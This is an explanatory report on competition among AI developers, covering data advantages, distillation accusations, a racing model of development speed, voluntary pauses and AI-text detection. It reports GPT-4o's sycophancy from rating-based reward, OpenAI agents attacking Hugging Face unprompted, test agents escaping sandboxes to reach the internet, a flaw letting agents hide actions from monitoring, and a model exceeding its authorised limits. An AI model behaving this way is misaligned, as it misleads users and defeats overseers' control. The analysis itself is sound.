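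The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality counts for 70% of the total and approval for the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.62. If quality counts for only 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.68, and training favours the lower-quality answer.

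More users wouldn't have solved this problem. With a hundred times as many ratings, the average is about ten times as precise, which helps if people click carelessly. But if people tend to rate flattery too highly, the average will still be too high for flattering answers, however many ratings there are.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Because the update combined several changes, outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy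 came from the ratings.

### When a lead in data lasts

Hagiu and Wright model competition between two companies that learn from their customers. A customer values company i's product at

sᵢ + fᵢ(min{Nᵢ, Mᵢ}).

Here sᵢ is what the product is worth without any customer data, Nᵢ is the number of periods in which the company has served the market, and fᵢ is the value it gains from the data it collected in that time. Mᵢ is the point after which more data adds nothing. Once both companies have passed that point, a newcomer E beats an incumbent I if

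s_E + f_E(M_E) ≥ s_I + f_I(M_I).

The number of past customers no longer matters.

For example, suppose the incumbent's product is worth $10 a month without data, and data adds up to $5. A newcomer with better methods has a product worth $12, to which data could add $4. With full data, the newcomer's product would be worth $16 and the incumbent's $15. Until then, the newcomer must charge at least $3 less than the incumbent, and must lower its price further if the incumbent cuts its own to keep the newcomer from learning. Later it can charge only $1 more than cost. If it gained the full benefit of data after a year of serving customers, it would need at least three more years to earn back the subsidy. Patient investors can therefore help a newcomer overcome a lead in data.

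*Is knowledge power?*, an article by Hagiu and Wright for the consultancy Oxera, sets out when a lead from customer data lasts. The data must add a lot of value and keep adding it as use grows. It must also be hard to obtain elsewhere, stay relevant, and lead to improvements that rivals can't easily copy. A smart thermostat doesn't meet these conditions because it learns a household's preferences quickly, so a rival soon catches up. Driver-assistance systems meet them more easily because the last fraction of a per cent of accuracy depends on rare situations and can save lives.

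Extra data about which chatbot answers users like seems to lose value early, since most of the gain in Singh and colleagues' experiment came from the first 30% of Arena data. Extra data may stay useful for longer with coding agents on long tasks, because one rare mistake can ruin hours of work. Usage data also goes out of date quickly. Cursor's method needs responses to the latest version of its model, so its advantage comes from its current traffic and would shrink if users left.

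What a company learns from one customer may help only that customer, as when a chatbot remembers someone's preferences. This makes people less likely to leave, which protects the developer's revenue, but it does not make the underlying model more capable. Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Data-enabled learning* that even when data from one customer helps others, the effect is usually weaker than in a telephone network, where each new member directly makes the service more useful. The International Center for Law and Economics, which is sceptical of treating data as a barrier to competition, finds few empirical studies of these effects.

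### Why a huge audience hasn't guaranteed a lead

AI developers can't use much of their users' data for training. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms rule out training on customers' data unless the customer agrees. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, paid mostly by businesses and software developers, so the customers who fund most of its compute add little to its training data. OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic generally left consumer conversations out of training until it announced a similar policy in August 2025, and it had already reached the frontier in coding by then.

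Developers can also make practice problems without users. They can take a real codebase with tests, delete the code for one feature, and ask the model to rebuild it. The tests that the deletion broke then show whether the model succeeded. One codebase can yield many such tasks at little cost. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks to train Composer 2.5 as it had for Composer 2, even though it had a vast supply of real requests. GitHub used a large reasoning model to judge the output of its edit-suggestion model during training, which let it use code samples that no person had labelled.

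A large audience does not guarantee leading AI models. More than three billion people use Meta's apps every day, but its models have trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The posts and photographs on those apps contain few examples of a person directing an AI through a task. Hagiu and Wright describe a similar case at x.ai, a start-up (unrelated to the developer of Grok) that built an assistant to arrange meetings by email. Google had vast archives of email and calendar data, but x.ai's founder argued that they contained no examples of an AI agent negotiating a meeting time with a person.

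### Rivals that train on a model's answers

Wide access also helps competitors. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Many developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but a rival can do the same by sending the teacher enough questions. Requests from other customers make this harder to detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

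In 2026, US developers repeatedly accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. In February, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest its models' answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies that month and, according to the radio station WDEZ, seven in September. OpenAI also accused Moonshot, which has denied developing its models through distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

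| Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | More than 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People linked to Moonshot | Related activity across more than 15,000 users |

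Anthropic reported that the companies it accused in February wanted more than finished answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a response and to grade other answers, which would provide rewards for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic used internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data to link the accounts to the companies, but it hasn't published that data in a form outsiders can check. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. The account data could identify who sent requests, but not how much the answers improved a rival's model. The evidence for more recent claims is weaker. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*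 relays an anonymously sourced report in The Information that both companies relied heavily on Astra's outputs for their latest models. Nobody has published records that confirm it.

Chinese researchers' publications show that some of them train models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in November 2026, is based on a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one 2024 paper, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University team selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though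 OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

The documents don't show how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, which is now a matter of months. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Distillation also requires a capable base model and chips to train on. It probably helps followers much more than it advances the frontier, because a student model mostly learns what its teacher can already do.

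Blocking distillation could show how much followers depend on it, because they should fall further behind if it is the main cause of their progress. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90–99%. According to sources cited by IBTimes UK, however, the Chinese companies responded by turning to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. As long as distillers can switch to a less protected frontier developer, their progress after another tightens access is weak evidence of how much they depend on distillation.

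## How commercial competition speeds development and what slows it

A leader whose rivals are a few months behind can't slow down for long without losing its lead. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

Economists have studied this pressure in patent races. Suppose three companies are level, and the one that finishes first will probably dominate a valuable market. Each can gain by finishing a month before the others. If all three finish a month earlier, nobody's chances have improved, but they have had a month less to make the product safe. They would do better to agree on a slower pace, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement.

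### Gan's racing model

Gan (2026) quantifies how competition affects the pace of AI development in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model reuses the setting of Gan's work on safety research, in which AI goes from automating coding to beating top human experts while compute doubles every six months. Each developer divides its chips among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Arriving earlier gives a developer a better chance of a commercial prize, but every developer's research adds to the risk of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI, that would wipe out all of them. This risk rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge grows.

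Safety research gets a fixed 5% of compute. Each developer then chooses the share for capability research that maximises

e^(−H) × e^(−r × T) × (p × Π + B).

H is the total hazard from all developers, and e^(−H) is the chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe. T is the month in which this developer arrives, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. B is the company's value without the prize, Π is the prize, and p is the chance of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level.

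In an invented example that uses Gan's proportions, B is $100 billion and the prize is $300 billion, so each of three evenly matched developers has an expected stake of $200 billion. Arriving a month earlier raises a developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth $5 billion, or 2.5% of its stake. Getting the money sooner is worth another 0.25%. The developer will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay cuts H by at least 0.0275. Because its own research causes only a third of the hazard, a month's delay by all three would have to cut H by three times as much, or about 0.083, for the developer to accept it.

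In general, the race settles at the pace where

V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

V is the cut in H from one more month of delay by everyone, N is the number of developers, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is one half here. Discounting and the shared hazard contribute 0.75% a month, and the prize contributes 7.5%. If a common rule set the same research share for everyone, all three developers would arrive together at any pace, and one of them would still win the prize. They would lose only the 0.25% discount for each month of delay, so they would keep slowing down until V fell to 0.25%.

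| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
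| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

### Why large cuts in research cost few months

Racing developers put more than 800 times as large a share of their compute into research as they would under the common rule, but they finish less than four times as fast. As in Gan's other model, progress rises only with the square root of research compute, and a slower developer has more chips by the later stages. For a research share x, the arrival month T then follows from

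2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% / x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

With x at 25%, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or 3.59, and T is 22.1 months, about four months longer than at 50%. Raising x from 50% to the 95% ceiling saves only 3.4 months, even though that leaves nothing for customers.

Compute that doubles every six months grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months, compared with eightfold over 18 months. Gan assumes this growth continues whatever developers do, which is doubtful if customers and investors pay for chips because they expect better models. If a common rule reduced revenue, compute would grow more slowly, and progress with the same research share would take longer than Gan's formula predicts.

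### What the result depends on

The main inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates. The 50% research share is also assumed, and Gan chose κ so that the race would produce it. The model therefore can't test whether competition causes the present pace. It calculates how strongly the prize would have to attract developers for them to put half their compute into research while knowing the risk was 75%.

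Developers might believe the risk is lower. If it is 25%, racing developers need a month's delay to be worth only 1.7%, and the gap in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below about 11.8%, no value of κ reproduces the 50% share, and discounting and the shared hazard are presumably enough to explain the race without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe were 5–10%, though those questions weren't limited to a period of very fast progress.

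How much of the gap in risk the prize explains depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap. If each developer is first made to bear the full hazard of its own research, removing the prize accounts for only 39%. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A developer that bears a third of the danger weighs every private gain from speed three times as heavily against that danger as one that bears all of it.

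Gan also identifies limits to the model. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% research a stable choice. Each month at a dangerous level of capability is then so risky that hurrying through can be safer, and a developer does best either by nearly stopping or by going as fast as possible. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down. The model also assumes that developers can't change their research share midway and that revenue from customers doesn't count towards their payoff. Leaving out revenue matters because developers compete for customers every month, not only at the end.

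### When one developer slows alone

Gan calculates that if one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06% by itself, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. They slow down because each now expects a larger share of the prize and has more to lose in a catastrophe. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a common rule would achieve.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Mowshowitz reads its October prospectus as accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like an employee's, while leaving any other slowdown to the industry as a whole. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would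 lose to its rivals if it didn't get AI to improve itself.

A month later Anthropic did slow down alone. On 30 November it postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 more were to follow. Smaller experiments continued, so the company will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier model for capability research for the first 14 days after training. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

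Gan's formula gives a rough idea of the commercial cost. A developer that arrives six weeks after two level rivals has a 31% chance of the prize instead of 33%. In the invented example, that would cost it about $7 billion of a $200 billion stake. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases came before Anthropic's announcement, so they don't show whether Google will slow down in response.

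### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI held back its models several times in 2026, after incidents or worrying test results. In July, without being told to, a group of agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
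| From 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got onto the internet |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Indefinitely | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Precaution, with no incident |

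AInauten's news summary *openai zieht sicherheitskonsequenzen nach dem hugging face hack* mentions the August pause. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before restarting training with internet access blocked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide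 hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

These pauses probably had little effect on the pace of the field. If OpenAI had made no progress for 11 days, it would have lost about 0.4 ECI points at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Anthropic's six-week delay would amount to about 1.6 points if all of it carried through to its released models. Both losses are small compared with the roughly 13-point gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

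### Whether commercial stakes discourage or encourage caution

Large commercial stakes might make developers reluctant to pause. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic's weaker third quarter may show how quickly sales suffer when rivals' models pull ahead. Stock market investors could add to the pressure. Before Anthropic went public, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* warned that analysts might see the company as slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot. Mowshowitz explains that public shareholders have little direct power because the founders control the company through a special class of shares. Shareholders can still sell, which would make later fundraising more expensive and cut the value of employees' shares.

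On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times. He said the money raised strengthened that resolve. This is plausible in one respect, since a company with years of cash can survive a quarter of weak sales. But Anthropic already had plenty of cash, and it still has to grow fast enough to pay for its compute commitments.

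The same stakes could also make developers more careful, because a serious incident would threaten a much more valuable business. OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that the company held off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Caution may also save money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown suits developers because each stronger model costs more, and investors can more easily see a route to profit if companies aren't putting billions into an endless race. His argument is more convincing if all developers slow down than if only one does, because customers can't leave for a better model when everyone has slowed.

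Anthropic's shares rose 16% to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The rise counts against the idea that investors automatically punish a pause, but it can't show that they welcomed this one, because a broker began recommending the shares and Anthropic joined the MSCI indexes on the same day. A longer delay would be a better test. UA.News cites Yahoo Finance's warning that a delay beyond January could affect results in the second half of 2027.

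OpenAI's record suggests that developers pause because of incidents, and competition may determine how soon they resume. OpenAI may instead have resumed after 11 days because that was long enough to fix the problems. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because they don't know what OpenAI would have done without rivals. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary caution because no incident forced it, but it is a single case and followed months of public pressure.

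### Rules that would bind every developer

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well. He wants evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

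The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed on 29 September, was much weaker. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. It covers internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Gan therefore predicts that it won't slow the race, although audits could reduce risk by making developers do more safety work. Even then, developers might offset some of that reduction by doing more capability research. If every developer put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, racing developers would raise capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

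In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would let regulators block the training or release of dangerous models. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build its successors. Anthropic's three unreleased models from July to October came roughly five weeks apart, so if each had counted as much more capable, the company's researchers would always have been working with a model at least one generation old. Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait is shorter than that gap, so it restricts research much less.

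OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI could surpass human intelligence and raising that limit as developers proved their safeguards. UA.News notes that they didn't explain what government would do or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

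Critics doubt the motives behind these proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but points out that the person asking for a slowdown was winning that race. A rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front. Gan's model doesn't cover this case, since its developers start level. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier companies, though he leaves the threshold to regulators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy itself speeds up the race. Amodei says a leader can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the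 field.

Suppliers have different interests from developers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the case for a slowdown, and UA.News points out that fewer new models would mean fewer chip orders. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agreed to slow down might count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Gan suggests that regulators could distinguish limits on research from agreements on prices or output. He also notes that a common research rule would leave more compute for customers.

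Under a national rule, companies would still face foreign competitors. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country six months behind a leader that stops completely. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as the gap closes. If both countries agree to pause, compute keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster either could gain an advantage by breaking it. In Gan's example, the pause remains worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means that no voluntary agreement would hold. These figures also depend on the assumed payoffs and rate of catching up.

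## Whether better models are harder to detect from their output

Competition pushes developers to release new frontier models every few months, and existing detectors haven't been trained on their output. Detectors usually miss more of a new model's output than of its predecessors' output. But detectors also improve, because their makers retrain them and frontier models have themselves become good detectors. For ordinary prose, these improvements have so far more than made up for the lower detection rates on new models. Detection is still much weaker for scientific writing, AI text that imitates a particular author, and text that people and AI wrote together.

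### How detectors judge a text

A detector gives each text a score and labels it AI-made if the score passes a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of AI texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Among 10,000 human-written essays, a detector would flag 360 at a false positive rate of 3.6% and one at 0.01%.

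AUROC measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. OpenAI released one in 2019 for text from GPT-2 and claimed 95% accuracy. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), later evaluations found much lower accuracy, and OpenAI withdrew its newer detectors as problems with accuracy and bias persisted.

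Pangram Labs, which sells a widely used classifier, has put most of its effort into avoiding false accusations. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a method called "hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors". The company searches large collections of human text for passages that the classifier wrongly flags as AI-generated, has a language model write a matching passage on the same subject, and trains the classifier on both. Because both passages cover the same subject, the classifier has to learn differences in the writing.

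Predictability tests need no labelled examples. They measure a language model's loss on the text, the quantity that pre-training minimises. AI writing tends to use likely words, so a low loss suggests AI. Epoch AI explains that GPTZero, another commercial detector, also considers how much the predictability varies within a text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, point out that these tests work best with access to the model that wrote the text, which companies with closed models don't offer.

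People can be good detectors if they know what AI writing looks like. Russell and colleagues found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) that frequent users could recognise AI text without special training. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Regular chatbot use probably improves a reader's ability to detect AI text, much as retraining improves a classifier's.

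General-purpose models can also act as detectors if someone gives them a text and asks who wrote it. Watermarking is a separate approach that relies on a signal the provider adds, not on how the text reads.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues showed that no detector can do better than the difference between human and AI writing allows. They measure that difference by total variation distance, or TV. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains the idea with two lotteries, one that draws human texts and one that draws AI texts. If P_H(x) and P_A(x) are the chances that each lottery draws text x, then

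TV = ½ × Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no text can come from both.

Suppose only three texts exist. People write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and an AI writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3), or 0.3. The best detector attributes the first text to a person and the third to the AI, and guesses on the second. If half of all texts come from each source, its error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), or 35%. No detector can do better, because people and the AI both sometimes write each text.

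The limit also applies at every threshold, where the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV:

detection rate ≤ min(false positive rate + TV, 1)

AUROC is the area under a graph of the detection rate against the false positive rate. The area under the highest possible graph gives Sadasivan and colleagues' bound:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the TV is 0.5, the AUROC is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If the TV is 0.1, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, little better than guessing.

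| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless for accusing anyone. When the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.5, even the best possible detector misses about half of AI texts if it may wrongly flag only 1% of human texts.

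The inequality also means that a detector's results set a lower bound on TV. If a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, TV must be at least 0.89 for texts of that kind. A poor result doesn't prove that TV is small, because a better detector might find differences that this one missed. To find out whether AI writing has become more human, researchers therefore need results from the best available detector, since an old one's score is much less informative.

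### More text makes detection easier

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but argue that it is too pessimistic when a detector can see several samples from the same source, such as hundreds of posts from a suspected social media bot. The TV between two large collections of posts is higher than between two single posts, and it approaches 1 as the collections grow.

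For example, if one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 60%, the TV between them is 0.1. Someone who sees one toss and guesses which coin it was will be wrong at least 45% of the time. With 100 tosses the lowest possible error rate falls to about 16%, and with 400 it falls to about 2%. If the second coin landed heads only 55% of the time, it would take 400 tosses to reach 16%.

Chakraborty and colleagues found that the number of samples needed for an AUROC of A grows roughly as

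(1/TV²) × ln(1/(1 − A)).

Halving the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text quadruples the number of samples a detector needs, while raising the detection target from 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles it. If AI writing became steadily more like human writing, detectors could keep up for a while by examining more text, but the amount needed would rise quickly.

That solution isn't always available, because a teacher may have only one essay, and an account that posts a mixture of human and AI text breaks the assumption that all samples come from the same source. A longer text also helps less than the formula suggests if its sentences resemble each other, because repeated evidence adds little. Length still matters in practice. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. Their business school, Chicago Booth, reports that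 the detectors did reasonably well on medium and long passages but lost accuracy on passages of under 50 words.

### Whether capability lowers TV

Neither result shows that better models have a smaller TV. Both take TV as given and work out how well a detector can do, and the bound holds for any two distributions. Sadasivan and colleagues did present some evidence, from simulated data and from estimates of TV, that more advanced models can be closer to human text. They described this evidence cautiously because TV is hard to estimate from a limited number of texts.

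Pre-training gives one reason to expect the output of better models to become more like human writing. It lowers a model's loss on mostly human text, and a model with the lowest possible loss would reproduce the distribution of that text exactly. But even a small gap adds up over a passage. If the loss is 0.01 per token above the minimum, the total over 500 tokens is 5, which can give a detector ample evidence.

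Later training by reward tends to make a model's output easier to detect, because it gives the model habits that most people's writing lacks. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, provide evidence that these habits survive in strong models. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 texts by 34 models without saying which model wrote each one. For texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, it named the right company 98% of the time. It could hardly have done so if those companies' models all wrote just as people do.

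More capable models are also better at following instructions, including instructions to sound like a particular person. A stronger model could therefore be just as easy to detect in its ordinary style but harder to detect when a user asks for a different one.

### Old detectors and new models

The clearest way to measure whether better models are harder to detect is to keep the detector the same and change the models that write the text. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* with 15 general-purpose models, each used as both writer and detector. Each model wrote 1,000 texts from the same prompts, typically 150 to 300 words long. Every model then judged all 15,000 of these texts and 1,000 human texts, with the same instructions and no training for the task.

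| Generation of detector | AI texts missed, writers from 2023 to early 2024 | AI texts missed, writers from 2024–25 | AI texts missed, writers from 2026 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

Detectors from 2026 missed 6.1% of text by models from 2024–25 but 13.4% of text by models from 2026. The middle generation of detectors also did worse on text by the newest models. The oldest detectors didn't, but they already missed nearly all AI text because they labelled almost everything human.

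The change between generations of detector was much larger. When each generation was tested on AI models from its own period, the share of AI text it missed fell from 84.1% to 39.6% and then to 13.4%. The models had become better writers, but detectors had improved more. The oldest group contains only two models, and a false positive rate of 3.6% is still far too high to justify accusing students, so the table is better evidence of the trend than of what a school should use.

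Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, found a steeper fall on mathematical writing. They took papers written before ChatGPT, removed a proof or a paragraph of prose, and had a model fill the gap using the rest of the paper. They then trained three detectors on passages from 15 models. One reads the paper's LaTeX source (the code that produces the page), another reads text extracted from the PDF, and the third, SnapJudge, reads an image of the page.

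While Huang and colleagues were working, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They tested the existing detectors on both models, then retrained them with 269 passages from Astra and 881 from Opus 5.5, about 1.5% of the training data. The table gives detection rates at a threshold that wrongly flags 0.005% of human passages.

| Detector and type of passage | Earlier frontier models | Astra, old detector | Astra, retrained | Opus 5.5, old detector | Opus 5.5, retrained |
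|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX, proofs | 82.4% | 39.5% | 78.9% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| LaTeX, prose | 90.7% | 46.5% | 53.0% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| Extracted text, proofs | 75.2% | 27.4% | 64.5% | 39.1% | 61.5% |
| Extracted text, prose | 86.2% | 40.5% | 54.7% | 42.2% | 46.9% |
| Image, proofs | 78.2% | 19.9% | 75.3% | 42.7% | 59.4% |
| Image, prose | 85.6% | 22.1% | 64.2% | 27.1% | 60.4% |

Detection fell by about half or more on nearly every measure. Part of the fall may come from unfamiliarity, because the detectors were trained on earlier frontier models but not on the new ones. Huang and colleagues had measured that effect separately with smaller versions of their detectors, by leaving one model out of training and testing on it. SnapJudge's detection rate dropped only from 88.0% to 81.2% on proofs and from 84.7% to 80.6% on prose. That test allowed 20 times as many false positives, which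 makes a drop less visible. Even so, the gap between the two drops is large enough to suggest that the newest models write in ways that older ones did not.

Retraining on very little data recovered much of the loss on proofs, so the new models still leave traces in mathematics. Retraining barely helped the LaTeX detector on prose by Opus 5.5. The individual percentages are rough because there were only 100 passages for each model and type, and more training data might raise them.

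Better models have weakened predictability tests the most. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test called Binoculars caught 10.1% of the LaTeX prose by ten open-weight models but only 0.2% of the prose by five frontier models. Fast-DetectGPT, another such test, caught 15.4% and 1.1%. Huang and colleagues' own LaTeX detector caught 94.3% and 95.7%, so the frontier models' prose still differed from human prose, but no longer in the ways that predictability tests measure.

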